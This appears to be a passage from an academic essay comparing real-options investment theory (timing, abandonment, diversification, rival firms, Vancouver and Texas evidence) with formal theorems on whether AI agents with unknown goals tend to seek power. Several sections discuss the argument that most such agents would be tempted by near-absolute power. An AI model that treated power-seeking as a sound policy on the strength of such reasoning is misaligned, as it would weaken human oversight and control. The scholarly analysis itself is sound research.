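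More volatility makes the option more valuable because the owner benefits from large rises and can ignore large falls. It also makes the firm wait longer to invest. Pindyck uses these effects to explain why oil companies paid more than ever for offshore leases in the mid-1980s but spent less on developing them, at a time when oil prices had fallen but become harder to predict. The explanation fits, but one episode is weak evidence. McDonald and Siegel add that more volatility can make the option less valuable if investors dislike risk and the project tends to do well when the stock market does.

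By contrast, a higher payout rate lowers the multiple. If δ is 8% and the other figures stay the same, the multiple drops from 2 to about 1.4. If δ is very large, the multiple is close to 1 and the textbook rule is nearly correct. Keeping the option open forever is optimal only when δ is zero, because the firm then loses nothing by waiting, however valuable the project becomes.

The effect of interest rates depends on what else changes. Pindyck holds the payout rate fixed and finds that higher interest rates make firms wait for a higher multiple. McDonald and Siegel instead hold the project's expected growth fixed, so a higher interest rate also makes waiting more costly and lowers the multiple. In one of their cases, the multiple falls from 2 to 1.56 as the interest rate rises from 2% to 5%.

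This rule assumes that the option never expires and that only one firm holds it. But on the last day of a Gulf lease, the company gains nothing by waiting, so it should develop any field worth more than it costs to develop. McDonald and Siegel found no general formula for options with a fixed end date. They do allow for the chance that the project's value suddenly drops to zero, perhaps because a rival brings out a better product. A 10% chance of this each year would lower the multiple from 2 to about 1.5.

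A firm that follows the rule perfectly may still never invest, so an unused option is not necessarily a mistake. If investors are indifferent to risk, the value of the $100 million project has no upward or downward trend, and it has only an even chance of ever reaching $200 million.

### Other kinds of option

The right to put off an investment is one of five basic types of option in Trigeorgis and Reuer. The examples below are theirs, and the last column shows how the reasoning above applies to each.

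| Option | Example | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Defer | Delay entering a market while demand is unclear | When the market is worth enough to cover both the cost of entry and the lost option |
| Grow | Take a stake in a foreign company, with the possibility of buying the rest | When the rest is worth clearly more than its price |
| Change scale | Expand or shrink a plant or an outsourcing contract | When the change is worth more than its full cost, including the loss of later choices |
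| Switch | Move production between subsidiaries in different countries | When the saving covers the cost of moving, and the likely cost of moving back |
| Abandon | Leave a market or sell a technology | When the sale is worth enough more than carrying on |

McDonald and Siegel point out that scrapping a project is the same problem as starting one, except that the firm gives up a plant of uncertain value and receives a fixed scrap price. With r and δ at 4% and volatility at 20%, the firm should keep the plant until the scrap price is twice what the plant is worth in operation. Under the textbook rule, it would sell as soon as the two were equal. The firm should wait longer than that because the plant's value might recover and scrapping can't be undone.

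So there is a range of conditions in which a firm should neither enter a new business nor leave one it is already in. Li, James and colleagues (2007), in *Real Options*, a review of the management research, call this a "zone of inaction" that widens as uncertainty and irreversibility increase. In the early 1980s, for example, US imports responded slowly when the dollar rose, and more slowly still when it fell back. Foreign companies that had paid to enter the American market had a reason to stay even after the conditions that attracted them had ended. As a result, a firm that sensibly holds on to a losing business can look just like one whose managers won't admit a mistake.

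Growth options usually require a firm to act early. A drug company must pay for research before it gains the right to sell a new medicine, and the research may look like a bad investment if one counts only the income it brings in directly. Suppose an early trial costs $1 million and has a one-in-five chance of leading to a product with a net value of $10 million. The trial earns nothing, but it gives the company a prospect worth $2 million on average, and the company can stop if the results are poor.

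Whether uncertainty favours waiting or starting therefore depends on how the firm can find out more. Li and colleagues describe Pindyck's later work on projects such as nuclear power plants, which take years to build. The firm learns exactly how much labour and material a plant will need only once construction is under way, so this uncertainty is a reason to start. The prices of steel and cement will change whether or not the firm builds, so uncertainty about them is a reason to wait.

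The value of one option also depends on which others the firm holds. If a firm can cheaply shut a plant during bad years, building too early is less risky, so the option to delay is worth less. Adding the separate values of the two options would therefore overstate their combined value.

Options cost money to keep, too. Trigeorgis and Reuer divide an option's life into four stages: noticing it, acquiring it, maintaining it and exercising it. They recommend that a firm assign teams to watch for the conditions that should trigger a decision, and reward managers in a way that gives them a reason to act on those conditions. The formula for V\* leaves out these costs and assumes that the firm will act when it should. Adner and Levinthal, two management scholars, doubt that organizations reliably do so.

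### Why shareholders may not need a diversified firm

Portfolio theory began with Markowitz in 1952, and its central idea is that the risk of a collection of investments depends on how their returns move together. Suppose each of two shares will return either 20% or nothing, with equal chances. An investor who puts everything into one share has a 50% chance of earning nothing. If the shares are independent and the investor buys equal amounts of both, that chance falls to 25%, and the average return is still 10%. If one share always returns 20% when the other returns nothing, an investor with equal amounts of both always earns 10%.

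*Diversification, portfolio analysis and the uneasy case for conglomerate mergers* (Levy and Sarnat, 1970) made the best-known early case against inferring from portfolio models that a company should own several unrelated businesses. An investor who wants to own part of an airline and part of an oil company can buy shares in both. If the two companies merge, the investor gets nothing new and can no longer choose how much of each to hold.

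The argument doesn't apply to managers, who can't spread their careers over dozens of employers. *Risk Reduction as a Managerial Motive for Conglomerate Mergers* proposes that managers pursue conglomerate mergers to reduce their own risk. Owners may benefit too. Marshall, Yawitz and Greenberg (1984), in *Incentives for Diversification and the Structure of the Conglomerate Firm*, argue that profits in a diversified firm depend less on luck, so they are a better guide to how hard the managers worked. Managers whose pay depends on profit also face less risk, so they may accept a lower average salary.

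Marshall and colleagues argue that diversification benefits shareholders only if it changes the income that the businesses produce, because shareholders can rearrange their claims on that income themselves. Sharing resources is the clearest way to do this. One sales force may be able to sell two products, and a factory that is idle in one business may be useful in another. Separate companies could in principle rent such resources to each other, but often they won't, for instance because the managers they would lend out know trade secrets.

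Cheaper debt is a more complicated case. Suppose two firms each owe $10 million and will each have either $20 million or $4 million to pay it with, independently and with equal chances. Each has a 50% chance of default. If they merge, the combined firm defaults on its $20 million debt only when both businesses do badly, so the chance of default falls to 25%. Lenders can expect to receive $17 million in total, up from $14 million.

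However, the lenders' extra $3 million comes from the shareholders, whose expected share drops from $10 million to $7 million. Before the merger, shareholders could walk away from one failed firm and keep the profits of the other, but now the successful business has to cover the failed one's debts. The total is $24 million either way, so the merger creates value only if it changes something else. It might avoid the legal fees and lost customers that come with bankruptcy, or let the firm borrow more and pay less tax. Shareholders also recover some of their loss if the firm can take out new loans at a lower rate.

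A diversified firm can also fund one business with cash from another. This helps when managers know a project is good but can't convince outside investors, who may suspect that any company asking for money is hiding something. It works best if the businesses need cash at different times. But the same freedom lets managers prop up a division that outsiders would rightly refuse to fund. Whether shareholders gain on balance, and whether the stock market values diversified firms at a discount, are therefore empirical questions.

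### When spreading risk reduces the value of options

The shareholders lost money because the merger replaced their two separate rights to walk away with one. Combining projects can cause the same kind of loss.

Suppose a firm can take on two independent projects, each equally likely to gain or lose 10, and it will learn how each will turn out before it decides. If it can accept or reject each project separately, it accepts only those that will gain. Each option is worth 5 on average, so the two together are worth 10. If it must accept both or neither, there is a 25% chance that the pair gains 20, a 50% chance that the gain and the loss cancel out, and a 25% chance that both would lose and the firm rejects them, so this option is worth only 5 on average.

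Li and colleagues trace the general result to Merton's *Theory of Rational Option Pricing* (1973). Under this result, separate options on several assets are worth at least as much as one option on the whole collection, if the terms are otherwise the same. A firm should therefore be willing to pay up to 5 to keep the two decisions separate, for example by running the projects on separate sites with separate contracts.

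How much a firm loses by tying projects together depends on how their results are related. The table gives the average value of three rights.

| What the firm may do | Results always opposite | Results independent | Results always the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject each project | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Accept both or neither | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Move one plant to the better project | 10 | 5 | 0 |

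Diversification can reduce the value of an option. Two projects with opposite results are ideal for reducing risk, because a firm that owns both can never lose. But the firm can never gain from owning both, so they are the worst possible pair if it has to accept both or neither.

The last row describes a firm with a single plant that must operate in one of the two businesses. Staying in either one is worth 0 on average, so all the value comes from the right to move. That right is worth nothing if the businesses always do equally well. Marshall and colleagues prove a more general version, in which equipment loses some of its usefulness when it moves. If it keeps 80%, the firm should move it only when the other industry earns more than 1.25 times as much per unit of equipment. The right to move is worth more when one industry tends to do well as the other does badly.

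Many firms fall between the first and last rows because they can take on more than one project but not all of them. *Managing a Portfolio of Real Options* (Anand, Oriani and Vassolo, 2007) includes limits on how many options a firm can exercise among the four things that determine a portfolio's value. Suppose the firm above can reject both projects but has enough money for only one. This limit makes variety valuable again, since the firm's choice is worth 10 if the results are opposite, 7.5 if they are independent and 5 if they are the same.

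Diversification can also reduce risk less when a firm holds options. Van Bekkum, Pennings and Smit (2009), in *A real options perspective on R&D portfolio diversification*, simulated two research projects that would each be worth 20 on average but cost 25 to complete. The firm completes a project only if it turns out unusually well, which happens about 16% of the time. With these figures, perfectly opposite results reduce the variance of the total payoff by only about a tenth compared with independent results, whereas they would remove all the risk if the projects were shares. The firm avoids losses by dropping bad projects, so one project's gains have no losses to offset, and about two times out of three neither project is worth completing.

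A firm that wants to be able to switch between businesses should have ones that use similar equipment and skills, so that switching is cheap, but one business should also be likely to do well when another does badly. These aims can conflict, because businesses that use similar resources often serve similar customers and so tend to do well or badly at the same time. *Resource Relatedness, Redeployability, and Firm Value* (Sakhartov and Folta, 2014) therefore treats the benefits of sharing resources between businesses and of moving them from one to another as a single problem.

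Suppose the firm with one plant could move into a business whose results are always the opposite of its own, but moving would cost 12 because the equipment is so different. It would move whenever its own business did badly, which is half the time, and gain 20 minus the cost, so the right to move is worth 4. Moving into a business with independent results might cost only 2. The firm would have reason to move only a quarter of the time, when its own business did badly and the other did well, but the right to do so is worth 4.5. That is slightly more than the right to enter the first business, even though the first looks better judged by correlation alone.

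## Where the assumptions agree and where they part

In an investment model, the firm is unsure of its payoffs, whereas in the power-seeking theorems, the observer is unsure of the agent's goal. These two kinds of uncertainty are easy to confuse because both produce formulas in which having more choices is worth more.

### One formula, two meanings

Suppose a company can open a shop in one of two towns, and the profit in each is equally likely to be anything from nothing to $1 million. If the company has to choose now, it can expect $500,000 in either town. If it can learn both profits first, it will choose the better town and can expect about $667,000. If it can learn the profits in *n* towns before choosing, it can expect n/(n + 1) million dollars. The POWER of a state with *n* places to settle one step away is also n/(n + 1).

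For the company, this is an average over things that might happen to it. It doesn't yet know which town is better, so the chance to find out first is worth the difference, about $167,000. POWER is an average over agents with different goals. Each agent already knows which place it likes best, so it gains nothing by waiting to choose. *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity* (McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow, 2004) quotes the economist Robert Merton, who wrote that if the future were certain, nobody would need to create options, because "we know now what we will do later".

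The agent and the company would respond differently to an offer of money for one of their options. In the eight-state world, an agent that prefers R1 to R2 would accept a dollar to have R2 closed for good. The company would want at least $167,000 to give up one of its two towns, since it might be giving up the better one. An agent that goes through the right entrance does so because its favourite place is there, and it doesn't care how many other places are there too. "Keeping options open" describes what an observer sees across many such agents, more of which go right than left. So neither theory explains why a firm would refuse a good price for a business it is certain it will never use, though option theory could explain the refusal if the firm were unsure.

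The two kinds of uncertainty can also occur together. An agent that knows its goal may still face chance events, and it can gain by waiting to see how they turn out. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats information as a kind of power for this reason. An agent that learns something for free can ignore it and act as it would have anyway, so learning never takes a possibility away. In Pindyck's widget factory example, the information isn't free. The firm that waits a year for news about the price loses a year's income, so it can't get everything by waiting that it could get by building now. Waiting is still better, but showing this takes a calculation in dollars, which requires knowing that the firm wants dollars.

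Managers may also be unsure what goals their firm will have later. A family business whose next owners might run it, sell it or move it abroad has a reason to pay for flexibility even if it can predict every price. Its managers are much like the observer in the theorems, except that they are trying to predict their own firm's goals. Tarsney rules this case out by assuming that agents are certain their goals won't change.

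### What delay and upkeep do to the count

Keeping more options usually takes time or money, and a small amount of either can reverse the tendency the theorems describe. Suppose an agent must choose between two paths. The narrow path leads to one place, which gives a reward of X every period from now on. The broad path leads to two places, and the agent will settle in the better one, which gives a reward of M every period. The agent knows the rewards of all three places, but we know only that they are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

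If both paths start producing rewards at the same time, the broad path is best for two-thirds of possible goals, because it leads to two of the three places and each place is equally likely to be the best one.

Now suppose the broad path starts paying one period late, and γ is 0.9. The narrow path is worth 10X in total and the broad path 9M, so the broad path is better only if 0.9M is greater than X. Since X is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the chance of this is the average of 0.9M, or 0.9 × 2/3 = 60%.

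Finally, suppose the broad path also costs 0.15 every period, starting immediately. It is then better only if 0.9M − 0.15 is greater than X, which happens about 45% of the time, so the path with fewer options is better for most goals. The table shows how the result varies with patience.

| The broad path | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | Unlimited patience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at once and costs nothing | 67% | 67% | 67% |
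| Starts one period late | 33% | 60% | 67% |
| Costs 0.15 a period | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Starts late and costs 0.15 a period | 19% | 45% | 52% |

The delay breaks the exact match in timing that Turner and colleagues' Proposition 6.9 requires, because "X from now on" has no counterpart on a path that starts a period later. Their theorem about average reward still applies, but few firms are nearly as patient as it assumes. If a period is a year, a discount factor of γ = 0.9 means a discount rate of about 11%.

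A deadline has a similar effect. If the agent doesn't discount but stops collecting rewards after four periods, the narrow path gives four rewards and the broad path, which starts one period later, gives three. The broad path is then best for exactly half of possible goals. With three periods, it is best for only 44%. A manager who expects to leave in three years may therefore have good reason to choose the narrow path when the firm's owners would choose the broad one.

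The upkeep breaks a different condition, and patience doesn't restore it. The theorems rely on shuffling rewards among states, but the upkeep of 0.15 stays with the broad path however the rewards are shuffled. Suppose the three payoffs are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and both paths start at once. Without upkeep, the broad path wins in four of the six ways to assign the payoffs to the three places. With upkeep, its best possible payoff is 0.55, so it loses whenever the narrow path pays 0.6 or 0.7, and wins in only two. Without upkeep, swapping 0.6 and 0.7 can turn a win for the narrow path into a win for the broad one, but with upkeep the narrow path wins both before and after the swap.

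A defender of the theorems can fairly reply that the cost is part of the environment and belongs in the model, which could, for example, include the agent's remaining money in each state. The theorems remain true of this larger model. But an agent that pays for the broad path now reaches states in which it has less money, and it can't do everything there that it could have done with the full amount. The broad path may then no longer contain a copy of everything on the narrow path, in which case the theorem does not apply. Finding out what most agents would do then requires choosing a distribution of goals and doing the calculation, as above.

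Investment models often include switching costs. *Real Options: Added Returns versus Added Risk* models a firm that can move its resources from one business to another at a cost. If the cost is too high, the firm never moves them, and its risk and return are the same as if it didn't have the option. Counting a firm's options without considering these costs can therefore overstate how much freedom it has.

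Choosing also takes effort. Gallow points out that a longer menu takes more thought, so it can be rational to prefer a short list that someone else has picked. The theorems leave this out because their agents find the best policy without effort. Suppose instead that an agent must decide beforehand how many places to examine, and that examining each one reduces the agent's payoff by 0.01. The agent then does best to examine nine. Adding a tenth would raise the average payoff from the best place by only about 0.009, which is less than the 0.01 lost by examining it.

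Gallow adds that having more options than other people can cause resentment and competition. He also distinguishes what is useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his goals, but he doesn't try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Some people have told him that a superintelligent system could acquire resources at little cost. He replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so they are already assuming something about what the system wants.

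That reply also weakens the example above as an objection to the theorems, since the reversal assumes that every agent dislikes paying 0.15. This is a safe assumption for a firm if the cost is in dollars. For an agent with completely unknown goals, it is safe only to the extent that the payment uses up something the agent needs later. Upkeep is therefore a clearer reason for firms to hold fewer options than for agents with unknown goals to do so.

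### When a rival can move first

In the earlier example of a $100 million project, a firm with no rivals should wait until the project is worth $200 million, and its right to wait is worth $25 million today.

Suppose two firms could build it, and only the first to build will profit. If one firm plans to build when it is worth $200 million, the other can do better by building at $199 million and taking the whole gain of $99 million. The first firm would then rather build at $198 million, and each has a reason to keep undercutting the other until the gain has almost disappeared, at about $100 million. Competition therefore reduces the value of the right to wait from $25 million to roughly nothing.

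Firms in most markets share customers and can each add capacity a little at a time, rather than competing for a single prize. Grenadier (2002), in *Option Exercise Games*, modeled when such firms should invest and found that competition still removes most of the value of waiting, so firms invest when a project is worth barely more than it costs. A firm that waits for a high price may never see one, because its rivals add capacity as the price rises, which pushes the price back down.

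But each of Grenadier's firms plans in advance how it will respond to changes in demand and keeps to the plan even if a rival builds more than expected. Back and Paulsen (2009), in *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games*, showed that such plans are not stable if firms can respond to each other, because one firm could build early and gain at the expense of its rivals, who would then do better by cutting back. They found a stable outcome in which every firm takes this into account. In that outcome, the option to wait is worth nothing, and all the firms follow the textbook rule of investing as soon as net present value reaches zero.

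Steg (2024), in *Strategic Irreversible Investment*, found that some of the value of waiting can survive when two firms compete. In the model, each firm watches the other's capacity and adjusts its own. If one builds more than planned, the other also builds more, so neither gains by rushing. How much of the value survives depends on how aggressively the firms respond, and ranges from zero up to a limit. Simpler strategies lead to what Steg calls a "preemption trap", in which neither firm makes any profit from waiting.

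These models lead to different conclusions about markets that could look very similar from outside. An outsider therefore can't easily tell whether a firm that invests early is ignoring the value of waiting or has correctly concluded that its rivals have eliminated that value. This is much less of a problem with offshore leases, because no other company can drill the block while the lease lasts.

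A firm with rivals can also profit from giving up an option, because an investment it can't undo may change what its competitors do. According to *Quantifying the Strategic Option Value*, this view is well established in game theory and industrial economics. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, write that firms must weigh the benefits of delay against those of commitment, and cite Ghemawat's book *Commitment* (1991).

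Suppose a firm has spent $10 million on a plant that will bring in $20 million if the firm has the market to itself. A rival is considering a similar plant, also for $10 million, which it couldn't resell. If both firms operate, each will bring in $6 million. Whether the rival enters depends on how much the first firm could sell its own plant for.

If the first firm could sell its plant for $8 million, it would do so as soon as the rival entered, because staying to fight would bring in only $6 million. The rival knows this, so it enters, takes the whole market and makes $10 million, while the first firm loses $2 million. If nobody would buy the plant, the first firm would stay and fight. The rival would then lose $4 million by entering, so it stays out. The first firm makes $10 million, so being able to sell the plant would leave it $12 million worse off.

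An agent alone in a fixed environment can't lose by gaining an option, because it can ignore it. The firm can't ignore its right to sell the plant, because the rival knows the firm would sell. A Markov decision process can represent this if the modeller includes the rival's behaviour in the rules for what happens next. Owning a plant that the firm can sell and owning one that it can't sell are then separate states, and the rival enters only after the first. The first state offers an extra move but doesn't lead to every outcome that the second does, so the theorems give no reason to expect most agents to prefer it.

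### Whether options can be ranked

The plant that can't be sold gives the firm fewer choices but a better future. To say which of two positions gives an agent more power, we have to compare their sets of possibilities even when neither set contains the other. Tarsney shows that there is no general way to do this without knowing more about the agent's goals.

Tarsney represents a situation as a decision tree, with branches for choices and for chance events, and assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility. Utility depends on the final outcome, whereas Turner and colleagues use a stream of discounted rewards. Each strategy gives every outcome some probability, and Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power if it can choose from a larger set of lotteries.

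The assumptions about the agent's goals are minimal. An observer has no reason to expect the agent to prefer one outcome to another, and can rule out only that the agent is indifferent to everything.

The clearest results are for nested options, where one position offers every lottery that another does and more. For example, one licence might let a firm sell in France and another in both France and Spain, with the same price and conditions. An agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the second, but it could choose the first if it cares only about France and picks at random.

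The agent is certain to choose the better position if it expands the agent's possibilities in every direction. Suppose that one position gives each of three outcomes a one-in-three chance, and that another lets the agent raise the chance of any outcome it likes by ten percentage points. The second position helps whatever the agent prefers, so the agent would even accept a small risk of something bad to reach it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power may work roughly like this, and that survival and free information are also at least as good as their alternatives in the nested sense.

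Tarsney acknowledges that almost every choice in practice closes off some option. He therefore relaxes the definition by relabelling outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues did with states. One set of lotteries counts as larger than another if it contains a relabelled copy of the other plus at least one more lottery. An agent with unknown goals is then at least as likely to choose the larger set, but not necessarily more likely.

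In one of Tarsney's examples, an agent that goes up gets outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If it goes down, it can choose between two lotteries, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Outcome 3 has the same chance in all three lotteries, and both lotteries below give outcome 2 a higher chance than the one above does. The agent therefore goes down if it prefers outcome 2 to outcome 1. If it prefers outcome 1, it goes up, and the second lottery below adds nothing for it. Each direction is equally likely, even though going down offers more options.

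In other cases, no ranking is possible. Suppose there are three outcomes and the agent must choose between two kinds of power. With a veto, it can rule out one outcome and gets an even chance of the other two. With a boost, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the other two.

An agent that likes two outcomes equally and hates the third should take the veto, which guarantees it an outcome it likes. The boost would leave a 20% chance of the outcome it hates. An agent that wants one outcome and doesn't care about the other two should take the boost, which gives it a 60% chance of success instead of 50%. Observers who know nothing about the agent's goals can't tell which case is more likely, so they can't say which position gives more power in a sense that predicts the agent's choice.

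An agent in between should take the veto if its middle outcome is more than a third of the way from the worst to the best. If the values of the three outcomes were independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, this would be true two times out of three. But that assumes something extra about the agent's goals, and a different assumption could reverse the answer.

As with the agents in the theorems, we could not rank all of a firm's positions if we knew nothing about its aims. A bank that will do reasonably well unless it fails should want to be able to rule out failure, while a start-up that will be worthless without a hit should want to improve its chances of one. Real-options theory assumes that both firms want to maximize their value in money, a goal the theorems leave open. It can then rank all positions, including these two, by estimating that value.

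Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be better than this for any agent, so the problem of ranking does not arise. Absolute power is probably impossible, but an agent's expected utility changes smoothly as its possibilities change, so being able to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty should be almost as attractive. Most agents would be tempted by it unless seeking it had serious downsides or they already expected to do very well without it.

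Tarsney contrasts this with a world like the present one, where nobody can hope for anything close to absolute power, and pursuing power is risky and rules out other good things, such as a quiet private life. He thinks we may learn fairly little from his results about agents in such a world. Firms operate in that world, so if they turned out not to accumulate options, this would be weak evidence about an agent that could realistically gain control over nearly everything.

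Power in Tarsney's sense doesn't always come at someone else's expense. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking. Each then has absolute power over the pizza. When people want different things and won't give way, one person's power is at least partly another's loss. The same is true of two firms competing for one market.

### Choices that nobody listed in advance

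Option models and power-seeking theorems both assume a complete list of what could happen. Adner and Levinthal argue that managers have no such list for many of the investments they call real options.

Someone who owns a share option can't affect the share price and can look it up at any time, so they can simply wait. A firm developing a technology has to act to learn about its prospects, and those actions change what the firm can do next. A failed product may suggest a different product, or different customers for the same one, which the firm may not have originally planned for. Adner and Levinthal accept that options reasoning suits investments with few possible responses, such as a factory abroad that a firm can use more or less as wages change.

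Open-ended exploration makes it hard to know when to stop. An experiment can prove that a technology works, but not that it would never work with more time or for other customers. Most such projects have no expiry date. Adner and Levinthal add that a senior executive can easily give up one project among many, but the manager who runs it may lose a career if it ends. Managers at one high-technology company used the name "death row" for projects that kept surviving after the firm had formally agreed to end them.

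This matters because the value of an option depends on using it well. The drug trial described earlier costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of leading to a product worth $10 million, so it gains $1 million on average if the company stops after a failure. Suppose instead that after each failure the team finds a new direction, which also costs $1 million but has only a 5% chance of success. Each extra attempt loses half a million dollars on average. If the company allows up to three, the project as a whole loses about $140,000 on average.

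Adner and Levinthal's remedy is to restrict projects in advance, with deadlines, milestones and a fixed target market. They admit that the firm may then throw away a valuable discovery made along the way. If each new direction in the example had a 20% chance of success, the company would be wrong to stop after the first failure. At the start, it may not know which kind of new direction it will find.

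McGrath and colleagues think this definition of an option is far too narrow. In their view, an investment has option value if it creates future choices and gives the firm better access to them than others have. Abandoning a project is only one of those choices. The firm might also resize or redesign the project, or apply the lessons elsewhere. They compare a firm to a ship sailing up an unknown river in search of gold. The captain can't set a sensible deadline before leaving, because the length of the river, the current and the obstacles become clear only on the way. The criteria for giving up should therefore change as the crew learns.

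They also argue that the difficulty of ending projects is a matter of management. A firm can make it easier by publicly limiting what it will spend, or by having different people start projects and review them. Their main practical example is a team that McGrath advised in 2001 on Bluetooth, a short-range wireless technology. The team had planned a large, irreversible investment in services for public places, but switched to small projects for customers who would pay to have an existing problem solved. The company later moved the work into one of its business units and closed the separate venture. Closing it was easier because the company had spent less. The example shows that redesigning a project can make it cheaper to redirect, but it is a single case from someone who took part, and nobody can say what would have happened under the original plan.

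Adner and Levinthal replied in *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004) that their critics had treated a strategic trade-off as a problem of implementation. They seem to be right that a firm that makes projects easy to stop will miss some discoveries, however good its managers are. Better management may reduce the loss, but the drug company above still has to decide whether to continue before it knows whether the new direction is promising.

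*Real Options Meet Organizational Theory* (2007) describes how a project gradually becomes entangled with a firm's routines and culture, so it costs more to abandon later than at the start. An option model that uses the original abandonment cost would then overstate the project's value.

McGrath and colleagues have the better argument about what counts as flexibility, since changing direction can be worth as much as stopping. But their broad definition makes it harder to test whether firms follow option theory. Almost any investment creates some future choice, so a researcher could describe nearly any sequence of investments as a firm using its options. Adner and Levinthal propose a more demanding test, in which firms that really manage projects as options should abandon more of them, and abandon them earlier, than other firms do.

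*Deepening the real options debate*, a recent article in the *Strategic Management Journal*, reports that the dispute left many people with the impression that real options had lost, and that their use in management research began to stagnate. The article defends the theory as a form of dynamic optimization, which means choosing today's action by working out how it affects the best choices available later. Such a model can include learning, organizational constraints and even managers' biases. Sakhartov (2026), in *Real options theory*, similarly argues that only a few of the theory's predictions follow from verbal reasoning and that most need a formal model. He argues that this is what separates real options from other theories in which earlier choices shape later ones.

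This defence answers the complaint that "real option" is just a new name for investing in stages. We can use a formal model to calculate when the next stage should go ahead, and so show that a firm got it wrong. The defence also answers part of the complaint about exploration. The drug company could include possible new directions in its model, with a probability for each, and calculate when to stop. But someone still has to list the directions and estimate the probabilities, so the calculation will leave out any discovery that nobody has thought of, which may be the most valuable one.

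The power-seeking theorems have the same limitation, because they fix the possible states or outcomes in advance. Turner and colleagues assume a finite set of states and fixed rules for moving between them. An agent may fail to find a valuable action, but that action was in the model from the beginning. Krakovna and Kramar let an agent enter states it never saw in training, but the modeller has already listed those states. Tarsney also assumes a fixed, finite set of outcomes.

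Gallow can assign probabilities to everything that Sia, his imaginary agent, might want, but he says he knows of no natural way to assign them to all the decisions she might face. He therefore has to specify each decision before he can ask what she would do. A company that invents a product changes the decisions that it and its rivals will face, and we can't work out how many new possibilities it has created by shuffling rewards among the old ones.

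## Investment records: do firms wait, hold and use options?

Land, oil fields and mines are good for testing option theory because researchers can list the owner's choices in advance, which they can't do for a new technology. The owner can build or leave the site empty, drill or wait, and run the mine or shut it. Researchers can also use market data to find the prices the owner faced at the time.

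Researchers can use records of these decisions to test only part of the comparison with the power-seeking theorems. They assume that a company wants money, then ask whether it waits as long as that goal requires. Even perfect timing would show only that flexibility serves one goal, whereas the theorems concern most goals. Testing the theorems in the same way would take many owners with different goals in the same position, such as an oil company, a conservation trust and a government fuel reserve holding identical leases. Even then, their goals would be ones that people actually have, which could be very different from randomly shuffled goals.

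### What buyers pay for the right to wait

If waiting is valuable, an empty site should sell for more than its owner could gain by building on it today. Quigg (1993), in *Empirical Testing of Real Option-Pricing Models*, tested this with land prices in Seattle. An option model helped explain sale prices even after accounting for each site's value if built on immediately. The right to wait made up 6% of the price on average.

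That average of 6% is compatible with a theory in which it can be best to wait until a project is worth twice its cost. In the earlier example, a project costs $100 million and the firm should wait until it is worth $200 million. If it is worth $160 million today, the right to the project is worth $64 million, compared with $60 million for a firm that must build now or never. The right to wait accounts for the $4 million difference, about 6% of the total. If the project is worth only $100 million, building now gains nothing, so the right to wait accounts for the full value. An average of 6% may therefore mean that many sites were close to the point at which their owners should build.

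Quigg also calculated that commercial property would need a volatility of 18% to 28% a year to justify the land prices. At that volatility, if everything else matched the example, a developer should wait until a building was worth 1.9 to 2.6 times its cost. But land prices show only what buyers thought the right to wait was worth, and some of those buyers may then have built too soon.

### Oil drilling in Texas

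Under option theory, a firm should usually wait longer to invest when prices become harder to predict. Kellogg (2014), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, tested this on oil drilling in Texas. The prices of options on future oil reflect how much traders expect the oil price to move. When that expectation changed, drilling changed by about as much as it would have under the best possible plan. Traders' expectations also explained drilling better than past price swings did, which suggests that the companies were looking ahead.

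Kellogg estimated that a company would lose a significant amount of money by ignoring changes in volatility, so the drillers had good reason to pay attention to them. They also had few rivals, because Kellogg studied fields with a single operator.

### Option value, caution or lack of cash

When a developer leaves a site empty in uncertain times, the empty site doesn't show why. The developer may be protecting a valuable option, may simply dislike risk, or may have a bank that has stopped lending.

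Bulan, Mayer and Somerville (2009), in *Irreversible investment, real options, and competition*, tried to distinguish option value from caution. Using 1,214 condominium projects completed in Vancouver between 1979 and 1998, they estimated the chance each month that a developer who hadn't yet built would do so. When the volatility of local condominium prices rose by one standard deviation, a fairly typical change, that chance fell by 13%. A 9% drop in prices would have had the same effect. A one-percentage-point rise in the real interest rate cut the chance by 52%.

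Part of the volatility came from the stock market as a whole. Investors can't diversify that risk away, so ordinary finance theory already implies that they will demand a higher return for bearing it. The rest was specific to the neighbourhood. An investor with many holdings could disregard it, but a developer with an option should still wait, because local news might change the best decision. A typical rise in neighbourhood risk reduced building by 11%, and a typical rise in market risk reduced it by 8%.

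This doesn't rule out caution, because most of the developers were probably small or medium-sized local firms with no way to insure against a fall in Vancouver prices. So Bulan and colleagues looked at competition, which can make waiting less valuable because someone else may build first, but gives a cautious developer no reason to worry less about risk. The average site had 23 others within a kilometre where somebody would build in the next four years. At that level of competition, the usual rise in volatility reduced building by 13%. With 50% more rivals, the reduction was 9%, and for the 5% of units with the most potential competitors, volatility had almost no effect.

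The number of rivals did not, by itself, make developers more likely to build, which counts against the explanation that sites with many rivals were simply in places with strong demand. The finding that volatility delayed building less at these sites also counts against lack of cash as the cause of the delays, although Bulan and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. A bank that cuts its lending in volatile times has no obvious reason to keep lending where developers have many rivals.

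The measure of competition is imperfect because it counts buildings that went up later, which developers couldn't have known about for certain. Most developers also set up a separate company for each building, so some of a site's apparent rivals may have had the same owner. In some versions of the analysis, the effect of competition is only weakly distinguishable from chance.

Rivalry may also explain some building that looks foolish. At any given level of prices, Vancouver's developers were more likely to build when prices were falling fast. Grenadier had shown that a burst of construction in a falling market can come from developers who reason correctly about their competitors and each try to finish before prices drop too far.

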